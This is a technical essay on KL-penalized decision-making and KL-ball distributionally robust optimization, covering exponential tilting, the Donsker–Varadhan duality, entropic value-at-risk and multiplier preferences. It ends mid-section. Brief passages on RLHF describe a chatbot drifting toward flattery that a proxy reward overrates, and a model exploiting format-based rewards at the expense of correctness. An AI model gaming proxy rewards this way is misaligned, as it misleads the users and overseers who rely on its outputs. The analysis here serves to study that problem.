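# Exponential Tilting, KL-Ball Distributionally Robust Optimization and the Case for KL-Penalized Choice

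## Choosing under a KL penalty and the two reasons offered for it

KL-penalized choice is a rule for making decisions when the reward may be wrong. The agent starts from a reference policy, a probability distribution over actions that its designers already accept. It moves toward actions with higher reward only as far as the gain outweighs a penalty for leaving the reference. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The rule's best-known use today is training language models on human preferences.

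Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a separate field, deals with decision makers who doubt their probabilities. They consider a set of distributions around their best estimate and pick the decision whose worst expected result over that set is best. When KL divergence defines the set, the same algebra gives both the worst distribution and the optimal KL-penalized policy. Each is a reference distribution reweighted by an exponential and rescaled to sum to one, which statisticians call exponential tilting. One reason offered for the penalty, based on this shared form, is that it is a kind of robustness. A rival reason is that it guards against reading too much into limited data.

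### The objective and its solution

Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, r(a) for the reward of that action, and π0 for the reference policy. The agent chooses π to maximize

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

The first term is the average reward under π. The divergence KL(π‖π0) is zero when π equals π0 and positive otherwise. The coefficient β, a positive number, is the price in reward of one unit of divergence. The solution is

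π(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions. Every action keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The proof goes through the Donsker–Varadhan formula, an identity that links KL divergence to the logarithm of an expected exponential.

For example, a chatbot might have two possible replies to a question, one plain and one flattering. The reference policy flatters with probability 0.2, and the flattering reply scores one point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability to 0.40. This adds 0.20 to the expected reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.11. Raising the probability to 0.65 with the same β would add 0.45 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.47, which is worse than staying at the reference policy. A smaller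 β makes more flattery optimal, with a probability of 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.93 at β = 0.25. Only the gap between the two scores matters, because a constant added to both cancels against Z.

The objective predates its use in chatbots and applies more generally. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) proposes it as a replacement for expected utility when an agent cannot examine every option. As β approaches zero, the agent picks the best action, and as β grows without limit, it falls back on π0. The paper interprets the penalty as a measure of search effort. An agent can draw candidate actions at random from π0 and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. The first action it accepts follows exactly the tilted distribution, and a smaller β requires more draws on average.

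### Language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the action is a complete response to a prompt and the policy is the language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied an early version to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of the same text and used these choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Then they trained the language model to maximize that score minus β log(π/π0), whose average under π is the KL penalty. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, while summarization took 60,000.

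The score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the rating people would give a response if they could judge every one, and nobody can compute it. The proxy error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Suppose in the chatbot example that the reward model overrates flattery by 1.5 points, so that the flattering reply is really half a point worse than the plain one. The optimal policy then loses 0.10 in true reward compared with the reference at β = 1, and 0.37 at β = 0.25. A stronger penalty reduces the loss, but the policy still shifts toward the worse reply. Something similar happens in practice. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a controlled study by Gao and colleagues in which the proxy reward kept rising through training, while the score from a stronger reward model, used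 in place of the true reward, rose and then fell.

Developers now usually use the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples of good answers, as π0. They set β by hand, but it controls the divergence from π0 only imprecisely. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Implementations compute the penalty from the log-probabilities of individual tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token.

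The same objective covers training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Only the source of the reward differs, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe that the developers of some recent models have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, and that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. They also count a rule-based reward as a proxy. Such rules often give part of the score for putting the answer in the right format, and a model can learn the format at the expense of the mathematics.

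### KL divergence in a two-outcome gamble

For distributions Q and P over the same outcomes,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

with the natural logarithm. In words, it is the average under Q of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Consider a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and call this distribution P. Let Q be the same gamble with even odds. Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

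Swapping the two gives

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

So KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes its value. The first number is larger because Q puts half its weight on the losing outcome, where the two distributions differ by a factor of five, while the second calculation gives that outcome a weight of only a tenth. In the agent's objective and in the DRO problems below, the distribution that varies comes first and the reference comes second.

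The divergence can also be infinite. Suppose the seller of the gamble insists that it cannot lose, so P assigns probability 1 to a win. If Q allows a loss, even with probability one in a million, KL(Q‖P) includes a term with zero in the denominator and is infinite. KL(Q‖P) is finite only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Q can still rule out outcomes that P allows without making the divergence infinite. If P allows a loss with probability 0.1 and Q rules it out, KL(Q‖P) is log(1/0.9), about 0.11.

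For an agent, this means that an action with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability, however high its reward, because the exponential factor multiplies zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly derives the tilted solution for a reference policy that covers everything the trained policy might do. Language models give each possible next token some positive probability, so almost any response has positive probability too. But a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and for a long and unusual response it can be so small that no realistic reward would raise it to an appreciable level.

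### Ambiguity sets and worst cases

Ordinary decision theory evaluates the gamble under P and values it at 0.9. A decision maker who distrusts P can instead specify an ambiguity set, the set of distributions she takes seriously. DRO compares decisions by their worst-case expectation, the lowest average payoff under any distribution in that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey, traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. It describes DRO as a blend of stochastic programming, which relies on a single distribution, and robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. Robust optimization would value the gamble at 0.

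A KL ball is an ambiguity set that contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) at most some radius ρ. For the gamble, it is a range of winning probabilities around 0.9. With ρ = 0.1 it includes a winning probability of 0.8, whose divergence from P is 0.04, and excludes 0.7, whose divergence is 0.15. The worst-case expectation therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.8. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only P, so the worst-case expectation equals the ordinary expectation of 0.9.

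The worst-case calculation and the agent's objective both measure KL divergence from a reference, but the agent shifts its own policy toward high reward, while the imagined adversary in the worst-case calculation shifts the probabilities of outcomes toward low reward. The two can have different coefficients. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use both in one formula, the first to hedge against an uncertain reward model and the second to hold the policy near its reference. They set the two coefficients equal for simplicity, but note that the coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal.

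### Two rationales

Some of the reasons practitioners give for the penalty have little to do with error in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep their stories coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only the style. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it keeps the model's answers varied instead of letting them collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. In such cases the reference policy defines part of the goal. There are two arguments for using the penalty as protection against a faulty reward.

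One reason is statistical. The agent learned its reward from a finite sample, and a maximizer tends to pick the actions whose reward the sample overstates. Kuhn and colleagues note that some fields call this effect the optimizer's curse and others call it overfitting. A policy that stays close to a reference fixed before the data came in has less room to fit the noise. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theorems in learning theory, make this idea precise. The version in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds a policy's true return by its estimated return plus a correction, a square root in which the KL divergence from a prior is divided by twice the number of recorded trials. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the prior corresponds to the policy that collected the data, so it plays much the same role as π0. On this account, the penalty should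 shrink as the data accumulate.

The other argument is about robustness. The world may differ from the agent's model of it, or the true reward from the proxy, in ways that more data of the same kind would never reveal. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps a language model near the responses on which its reward model is accurate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar reason, and adds that in some settings the solution must stay close to a policy known to be safe. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization makes the problem worse, because as the policy changes it produces responses unlike those people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) formalize the argument by showing that maximizing reward minus the penalty is equivalent to maximizing reward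 after an adversary has altered it for the worse, within limits that β and π0 partly determine. On this account, the right penalty depends on how wrong the model might be, so a larger sample alone doesn't justify relaxing it.

The two kinds of error can occur together, but they can be analyzed separately. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives one bound for the error from using finitely many prompts and sampled responses, and another for the error from a learned reward that departs from the target. More prompts and responses reduce only the first. New human judgments can reduce the second if they cover the outputs the policy now produces. Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh comparisons on the policy's outputs as it changed during training. On one summarization dataset, people preferred the resulting model 71 percent of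 the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, the fresh comparisons made little difference.

Suppose the figure of 0.9 for the gamble comes from nine wins in ten plays. Its standard error is then about 0.09. After 900 wins in 1,000 plays it would be about 0.009, so caution about sampling error should shrink by a factor of ten. Now suppose that all 1,000 plays took place on a machine the casino has since replaced. Another 10,000 records from the old machine would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong win rate. In either case, a KL penalty holds the agent back even where the proxy is right. Is the penalty better justified as protection against having too few plays, or against a change of machine?

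## The worst case over a KL ball and its dual

Testing a few winning probabilities was enough to place the gamble's worst-case expectation between 0.7 and 0.8 at a radius of 0.1, because a two-outcome distribution has only one free number. With a thousand outcomes the adversary has 999 probabilities to set, and with a continuous reward infinitely many. Convex duality reduces all these searches to a search over one number:

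min { E_Q[r] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ } = max over λ > 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] − λρ }

The right side contains only the reference distribution P, the reward r and the adversary's temperature λ. The logarithm is the log-moment-generating function of the reward, evaluated at −1/λ, and it grows quickly when P gives low rewards an appreciable probability. The proof below assumes that E_P[exp(−r/λ)] is finite for every λ, as it is for bounded and Gaussian rewards. Rewards with a heavy lower tail need separate treatment.

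### From distributions to likelihood ratios

The first step replaces Q with the likelihood ratio L(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which mathematicians write dQ/dP. It is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of outcome x. If the adversary lowers the gamble's winning probability from 0.9 to 0.8, L is 0.89 for a win and 2 for a loss. Any Q with finite KL divergence from P has such a ratio. Conversely, any function L that is never negative and averages 1 under P defines a distribution. The objective and the constraint become averages under P:

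E_Q[r] = E_P[L r] and KL(Q‖P) = E_P[L log L]

The expected reward is now linear in L. Since y log y is a convex function, a mixture of two ratios that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. The problem is therefore convex, and Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve it through its Lagrangian, which replaces the limit on divergence with a price. In terms of rewards (they work with losses), the Lagrangian is

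E_P[L r] + λ (E_P[L log L] − ρ)

For any Q inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is no greater than E_Q[r]. Minimizing it over every L, including those outside the ball, can only lower it. Each value of λ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. To finish the proof, we must compute this bound and find a λ that makes it exact.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

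With λ fixed, the term −λρ is a constant and the adversary minimizes E_Q[r] + λ KL(Q‖P). Setting the derivative with respect to each L(x) to zero, with a multiplier c for the requirement that L average 1, gives

r(x) + λ (log L(x) + 1) + c = 0

So log L(x) equals −r(x)/λ plus a constant, and the candidate solution is

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−r(x)/λ) / M, where M = E_P[exp(−r/λ)]

This is an exponential tilt of P toward low rewards. A zero derivative identifies only a candidate, but an identity settles the matter without further calculus. For every Q with finite divergence from P,

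E_Q[r] + λ KL(Q‖P) = −λ log M + λ KL(Q‖Q*)

To prove it, take the logarithm of the definition of Q*, which gives log(Q*(x)/P(x)) = −r(x)/λ − log M, and solve for the reward:

r(x) = −λ log(Q*(x)/P(x)) − λ log M

We now average both sides under Q and add λ KL(Q‖P), which is λ times the average of log(Q/P). The two log-ratios combine into log(Q/Q*), whose average under Q is KL(Q‖Q*).

The right side of the identity depends on Q only through λ KL(Q‖Q*). That term is never negative, because log y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, so the average under Q of log(Q*/Q) is at most zero. It vanishes only when Q equals Q*. The tilt is therefore the unique minimizer, any other Q falls short of the optimum by exactly λ KL(Q‖Q*), and the minimum is

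min over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ KL(Q‖P) } = −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. We can check it on the gamble with λ = 0.881, where the right side is 0.831 and the minimizing winning probability is 0.743. If the adversary leaves P unchanged, the penalty is zero and the expected reward is 0.9, which is 0.069 above the minimum. If the adversary moves to even odds, the expected reward falls to 0.5 but the divergence penalty is 0.450, so the total is 0.950, which is 0.119 above the minimum. Both excesses equal λ KL(Q‖Q*).

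Reversing the sign of the reward gives the solution to KL-penalized choice. With β in place of λ, the reference policy π0 in place of P, and π* for the tilt of π0 toward high reward,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] − β KL(π‖π*)

The agent does best by choosing π*, and any other policy π lowers its value by β KL(π‖π*). In the chatbot example, with the plain reply scored at zero, the best attainable value at β = 1 is 0.295. The reference policy π0 gives 0.2, and the difference of 0.095 equals KL(π0‖π*).

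The same identity also recovers KL divergence from exponential averages. Set λ = 1 and let f stand for −r. Then E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] equals KL(Q‖P) minus a divergence that cannot be negative, so

KL(Q‖P) = max over f of { E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] }

with the maximum at f = log(Q/P). Mathematicians call two functions related in this way convex duals. PAC-Bayes proofs use the formula in this second form, to bound an average under a distribution chosen after seeing the data.

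### How the radius sets the temperature

The bound for a given λ is −λ log M − λρ. Suppose that for some λ, the tilt Q_λ at temperature λ satisfies KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the bound then equals E[r] under Q_λ, because the penalty λ KL(Q_λ‖P) and the term λρ cancel. Since Q_λ is in the ball, the worst case is at most its expected reward. The bound therefore equals the worst case, which proves the theorem for that radius.

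The gap identity also shows how far any other distribution in the ball is from the worst one:

E_Q[r] − E_{Q_λ}[r] = λ KL(Q‖Q_λ) + λ (ρ − KL(Q‖P))

Both terms on the right are nonnegative. The first measures how far the adversary's choice is from an exponential tilt, and the second is proportional to the radius the adversary leaves unused.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, addresses whether a suitable λ exists with a short calculation. Let t = 1/λ and ψ(t) = log E_P[exp(−tr)]. The tilt's divergence from P is t ψ′(t) − ψ(t), whose derivative is t ψ″(t). Here ψ″(t) is the variance of the reward under the tilt, so it is positive unless the reward is constant. The divergence therefore rises steadily from zero as the temperature λ falls, taking each value at most once. The slope of the bound as a function of λ is KL(Q_λ‖P) − ρ, so the bound peaks at the temperature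 where the tilt's divergence equals the radius ρ.

In the gamble, the odds of winning are 9 to 1 under P, and the tilt multiplies them by exp(−1/λ). This gives the following probabilities and divergences.

| Temperature λ | Probability of winning under the tilt | Divergence from P, and so the matching radius ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.073 |
| 0.881 | 0.743 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.408 |
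| 0.25 | 0.142 | 1.584 |

At a radius of 0.1, the temperature is 0.881 and the worst-case probability of winning, which is also the worst-case expected reward, is 0.743. The dual gives the same value, with a logarithmic term of 0.831 minus 0.088 for λρ. Other temperatures give valid but looser lower bounds of 0.741 at λ = 1, 0.703 at λ = 0.5 and 0.674 at λ = 2, so a poor guess for λ never overstates the worst-case expected reward.

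The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case reward falls as the radius grows, so increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers the gambler's worst case by about 0.009.

### When the ball includes certain loss

Suppose that P gives the worst outcome probability κ. As λ approaches zero, the tilt moves all its mass onto that outcome, and its divergence from P approaches log(1/κ). A radius below log(1/κ) has exactly one matching temperature. If the radius is at least log(1/κ), the adversary can make the worst outcome certain without leaving the ball, so the worst case is the lowest reward, r_min. No positive λ then attains the maximum in the dual. The bound at λ lies between r_min − λρ and r_min + λ(log(1/κ) − ρ), which both approach r_min as λ approaches zero. The theorem still holds if "maximum" means the value approached in the limit. Hu and Hong cover this case by allowing λ = 0.

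The gamble's threshold is log 10, about 2.30. With ρ = 3, the bound is −0.070 at λ = 0.1 and −0.007 at λ = 0.01, approaching the true worst case of zero. Kocuk (2020), in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, derives a related limit for a finite set of outcomes. No distribution on those outcomes has a divergence from P greater than log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in P, so a ball with a larger radius contains every such distribution. The two limits agree in the gamble because losing is the less likely outcome. They differ for a lottery ticket that wins once in a thousand draws. Its worst-case value reaches zero at a radius of 0.001, but the ball contains every distribution only once the radius reaches 6.9.

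Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, works out how the worst case depends on the reference probability of winning when the radius is fixed. At ρ = 0.1, any gamble with a winning probability of 0.095 or less has a worst-case value of zero. Above that point the value rises along a convex curve whose slope goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1. A reference probability of 0.99 gives a worst case of 0.92, while a sure win keeps its full value of 1. The sure win is unaffected because the adversary cannot introduce a loss that P rules out without making the KL divergence infinite.

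### Gaussian rewards and small radii

When the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation in the dual has a closed form, exp(−μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)). The bound becomes

μ − σ²/(2λ) − λρ

Its maximum is at λ = σ/√(2ρ), which gives a worst case of

μ − σ√(2ρ)

The worst distribution is also Gaussian, with the same variance and a mean that is σ√(2ρ) lower. A radius of ρ = 0.1 therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.45 standard deviations, and a radius four times larger lowers it by twice as much. The adversary uses the whole radius to shift the mean, because changing the variance would add divergence without lowering the mean.

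Hu and Hong derive the multivariate version, in which the payoff is a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities, such as the return on a portfolio. The adversary again changes only the means, shifting each quantity's mean in proportion to its covariance with the total payoff. Restricting the adversary to normal distributions does not change the result. They also show that if P belongs to an exponential family and the reward is linear in the family's sufficient statistic, an exponential tilt keeps P in that family. For example, if the reward is a Poisson count, the worst case is also a Poisson count, with a lower mean.

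For small radii, the Gaussian formula holds approximately for other rewards too. At a high temperature, the tilt's mean is about μ − σ²/λ and its divergence from P about σ²/(2λ²), where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of any reward with finite exponential moments near zero. Setting the divergence equal to ρ and eliminating λ yields μ − σ√(2ρ) once more. Lam proves this and derives the next term:

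worst case = μ − σ√(2ρ) + κ₃ρ/(3σ²) + smaller terms

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the reward has a long lower tail. The gamble has variance 0.09 and third moment −0.072. At ρ = 0.1 the first-order formula gives 0.766 and the second-order formula 0.739, against the exact 0.743. The Gaussian formula has no further terms because only the first two cumulants of a Gaussian differ from zero.

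For a small KL ball, the worst-case reduction in expected reward depends on the reward's standard deviation σ and the square root of the radius. Even a radius of 0.0001 allows a reduction of 1.4 percent of a standard deviation. According to *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020), the square-root rule holds for smooth φ-divergences generally, including KL and chi-squared divergence. If the adversary instead faces a penalty of λ per unit of divergence, the reduction is about σ²/λ, which is linear in 1/λ.

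Lam is mainly interested in systems where exact duality is unavailable. For example, the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue depends on a long series of arrival and service times, and Lam requires the adversary to draw each of them independently from the same altered distribution. Mixing two such joint distributions breaks the independence, so the problem is no longer convex. The square-root law still holds, but the variance in it is now that of a sum of conditional expectations, each of which measures how one draw affects the expected waiting time. An analyst can estimate this variance by simulation.

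### Choosing a decision against the worst case

Computing the worst case for each of a million possible decisions would still be slow. Hu and Hong's reformulation avoids this by choosing the decision d and the temperature together:

maximize over d and λ > 0: −λ log E_P[exp(−r(d, x)/λ)] − λρ

The dual turns the max-min problem into a maximization with one extra variable, λ. If the reward is concave in the decision d for every outcome x, the objective is jointly concave in d and λ, and standard methods find the optimum. When the expectation has no closed form, an average over samples from P can replace it. Ben-Tal and co-authors first treated ambiguity sets defined by φ-divergences for distributions on finitely many outcomes, and Hu and Hong later extended the KL case to continuous and unbounded distributions.

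Robustness can change which decision is best. The gamble has a higher expected reward than a guaranteed payment of 0.8 (0.9 versus 0.8), but at a radius of 0.1 its worst-case expected reward is 0.743, so the payment is better in the worst case. Robustness never reverses the order of two gambles with the same prizes, because the worst-case value never falls as the reference probability of winning rises. Hu and Hong similarly prove that a decision that minimizes the ordinary probability of failure also minimizes the worst-case probability, whatever the radius. Once the radius is large enough for the adversary to make failure certain under every decision, all decisions tie.

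A radius that looks modest for average rewards can be extreme when the requirement is to keep the probability of a rare failure below a fixed limit. Hu and Hong calculate that keeping this probability at or below 5 percent for every distribution in a ball of radius 0.1 requires a probability of at most 0.27 percent under the reference distribution. For a radius of 0.01, the reference probability can be as high as 2.5 percent. For a radius of 1, it must be below four in a hundred billion, which hardly any real system could meet or verify.

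Kocuk tested the finite version on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand, and on the problem of where to locate facilities. Each newsvendor experiment formed P from 100 simulated demands, chose an order quantity, and then computed costs for 100 fresh demands from the same distribution. The robust decisions had slightly higher typical costs than decisions optimized for P alone, but their costs varied less and the worst ones were lower. The newsvendor results are evidence of protection against a small sample, which is the gambler's problem after ten plays on an unchanged machine, but not of protection against a change of machine.

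### Entropic value-at-risk and the Chernoff bound

The optimized dual is also a measure of financial risk. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it, in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), and an earlier paper, as a bound on the size of a loss. Let Y be a loss, so that Y = −r. The value-at-risk at confidence level α is the smallest threshold that Y stays at or below with probability at least α. Banks use this quantity widely, but computing it requires the exact tail of the distribution. The Chernoff bound gives a cruder limit from exponential moments. For any t above zero, exp(tY) is at least exp(ta) whenever Y is at least a, so

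P(Y ≥ a) ≤ exp(−ta) E_P[exp(tY)]

Setting the right side equal to 1 − α and solving for a gives a threshold that Y reaches or exceeds with probability at most 1 − α. The lowest such threshold over all t is the entropic value-at-risk:

EVaR_α(Y) = min over t > 0 of (1/t) log( E_P[exp(tY)] / (1 − α) )

Substituting t = 1/λ, Y = −r and ρ = log(1/(1 − α)) turns the expression into the dual with its sign reversed. Entropic value-at-risk is therefore the highest expected loss over a KL ball, as *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2018) states. It equals the ordinary expected loss at level 0, where the radius is zero, and the largest possible loss at level 1, where the radius is infinite. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) shows that an optimal t exists exactly when the probability of the largest loss is below 1 − α, which is the condition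 κ < exp(−ρ) from the boundary case.

The Chernoff bound gives the worst case a second meaning that involves no adversary. If v is the worst-case expected reward at radius ρ, then under P the reward falls to v or below with probability at most exp(−ρ). A 95 percent confidence level corresponds to a radius of log 20, about 3.0. For a Gaussian loss, the entropic value-at-risk at that level is 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 for the true value-at-risk. At the radius of 0.1 used for the gamble, the guarantee is very weak. It bounds the probability of a reward of 0.743 or less by 0.905, but the gamble pays that little only when it loses, which happens with probability 0.1.

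Average value-at-risk, the mean loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, lies between the two at 2.06 standard deviations. It is also the worst-case expected loss over distributions whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − α). Any such distribution has a KL divergence of at most log(1/(1 − α)), because the divergence is an average of that ratio's logarithm. The KL ball of that radius therefore contains all of these distributions and more, so entropic value-at-risk is at least as large as average value-at-risk.

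Delbaen notes that Ahmadi-Javid's original proof of the KL representation also relied on an unstated compactness property of KL balls. Compactness guarantees that a worst distribution exists. The derivation above constructs one, so it doesn't need compactness. Explicit values are hard to derive from the general formula. For years one was known only for the normal distribution, until *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gave formulas for the Poisson, gamma, Laplace and several other distributions.

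### Earlier proofs and recent restatements

Donsker and Varadhan obtained their formula in the 1970s while studying large deviations, the theory of how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. Dupuis and Ellis made it a foundation of their 1997 book on the subject. In 2000 Petersen, James and Dupuis applied it to a control engineering problem in which the distribution of random disturbances may differ from the assumed one by a limited relative entropy. They converted this into minimizing an expected exponential of the cost, with a multiplier in the role of λ.

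*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) covers the history of the agent's side of the formula. It lists derivations of the exponentially tilted policy in path-integral control, control problems with KL costs and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and adds that researchers on language-model training largely rediscovered the policy. The note also proves an identity for the difference between any distribution's divergences from two tilts of the same reference. The gap identity is the special case in which one of the tilts is the reference itself.

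From this identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative, Dymetman derives several standard results by substitution alone. One bears directly on the worst case. If Q has the same expected reward as the tilt Q*, then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖P)

So among all distributions that lower the expected reward to a given level, such as 0.743, the tilt has the lowest divergence from P. Exponential tilting therefore solves both this problem, which is to find the smallest radius that allows a given expected reward, and the robust problem, which is to find the lowest expected reward within a given radius.

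In decision theory, Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, uses the same gap argument to prove the formula behind multiplier preferences, which put a price on the adversary's divergence instead of a limit. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, returns to the limit and combines it with a KL-penalized choice. The decision maker in this model does not know the state of the world and must pay for information about it before acting. Let θ be the state, u(a, θ) the payoff from action a, x_a the overall frequency of that action and ξ the price of a unit of information. With a known prior over states, the best choice probabilities in state θ are proportional to x_a exp(u(a, θ)/ξ), and the value of facing that state is

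H(x, θ) = ξ log Σ x_a exp(u(a, θ)/ξ)

This is the agent's Donsker–Varadhan optimum, with x as the reference policy and ξ in place of β. Melo then lets the prior vary within a ball around a benchmark μ. For a KL ball, the worst prior is proportional to μ(θ) exp(−H(x, θ)/λ). Melo asserts that the optimal λ is positive for every positive radius, but by Hu and Hong's boundary condition this is true only while the ball is too small for the adversary to make the worst state certain. Below that size, the solution contains two exponential tilts. The agent tilts its actions toward high payoffs at temperature ξ, and the adversary tilts the prior at temperature λ toward states where even the agent's best response is worth little. The cost of information fixes ξ, while λ depends on the radius and on how much H varies across states.

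## Limiting the shift, pricing the shift, and risk aversion

For a single gamble, the radius ρ and the temperature λ are two ways to specify the same worst case. A decision maker comparing many gambles must choose whether to hold ρ or λ fixed across them. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control from engineering into macroeconomics, named both options in 2001. Their definitions apply to acts, meaning anything whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world, such as a bet on the casino's machine. Under constraint preferences, the decision maker values an act at its worst expected utility over a KL ball of fixed radius ρ. Under multiplier preferences, λ is fixed and the adversary may choose any distribution, but λ times that distribution's divergence is added to the act's expected utility.

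### One Lagrangian, two rankings

Let K(ρ) be the value of an act under constraint preferences and V(λ) its value under multiplier preferences. In this notation, the dual of the worst case over a KL ball gives K(ρ) as the maximum of V(λ) − λρ over λ. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, pair it with a formula in the other direction:

V(λ) = min over ρ ≥ 0 of { K(ρ) + λρ }

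For the running gamble at ρ = 0.1 and the matching λ of 0.881, the constraint value is 0.743 and the multiplier value is 0.831, which includes a KL penalty of 0.088. If the casino offers a sure 0.75 instead, a decision maker who uses the constraint value accepts it, while one who uses the multiplier value prefers the gamble, although both consider the same worst-case distribution.

Subtracting 0.088 from every multiplier value wouldn't reconcile them, because the λ that matches a radius of 0.1 depends on the act. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* works through this dependence and shows that, when λ is fixed, the divergence the adversary chooses also varies with the act.

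Changing only the size of the stake is enough to show the effect. Suppose a ticket pays a stake on a win and nothing on a loss, and that rewards count directly as utility. The table gives, per unit of stake, the highest price at which each decision maker would buy the ticket and the lowest price at which she would sell it.

| Stake | Constraint (ρ = 0.1): buys at, sells at | Multiplier (λ = 0.881): buys at, sells at |
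|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.743, 0.999 | 0.895, 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.743, 0.999 | 0.831, 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.743, 0.999 | 0.725, 0.959 |
| 10 | 0.743, 0.999 | 0.203, 0.991 |

Under constraint preferences, the size of the stake makes no difference. Under multiplier preferences, a larger stake gives the adversary more to gain from each unit of divergence, while the penalty per unit stays the same. At a stake of 0.1, the buyer's worst distribution has a divergence of 0.0006 from P. At a stake of 10, the divergence is 2.3, and a loss is almost certain under the worst distribution. The buyer therefore prefers the gamble to a sure 0.75 per unit of stake when the stake is 1, but refuses it when the stake is 2.

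With a fixed radius, there is also a wide range of prices at which the decision maker will neither buy nor sell, even for a tiny stake. With a fixed λ, this range closes as the stake shrinks. In QuantEcon's diagrams, the indifference curves for constraint preferences (fixed radius) therefore have a kink where the payoff is the same in every state, while those for multiplier preferences (fixed λ) are smooth.

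### The axioms behind the KL penalty

Both kinds of preference belong to a larger family, variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini characterized in 2006. These value an act at

min over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) }

where u is the utility of the payoff and c is a convex cost that is zero for at least one distribution. With c(Q) = λ KL(Q‖P), they are multiplier preferences. With a cost of zero inside some set and infinity outside it, they are the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), which considers only the worst distribution in the set. Constraint preferences are the case in which that set is a KL ball.

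Nothing so far favors KL divergence over other penalties, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) identifies the behavior that does. The result concerns acts that pay a lottery with known odds in each state. The decision maker mixes two such acts by letting a randomizing device with known odds determine which one pays.

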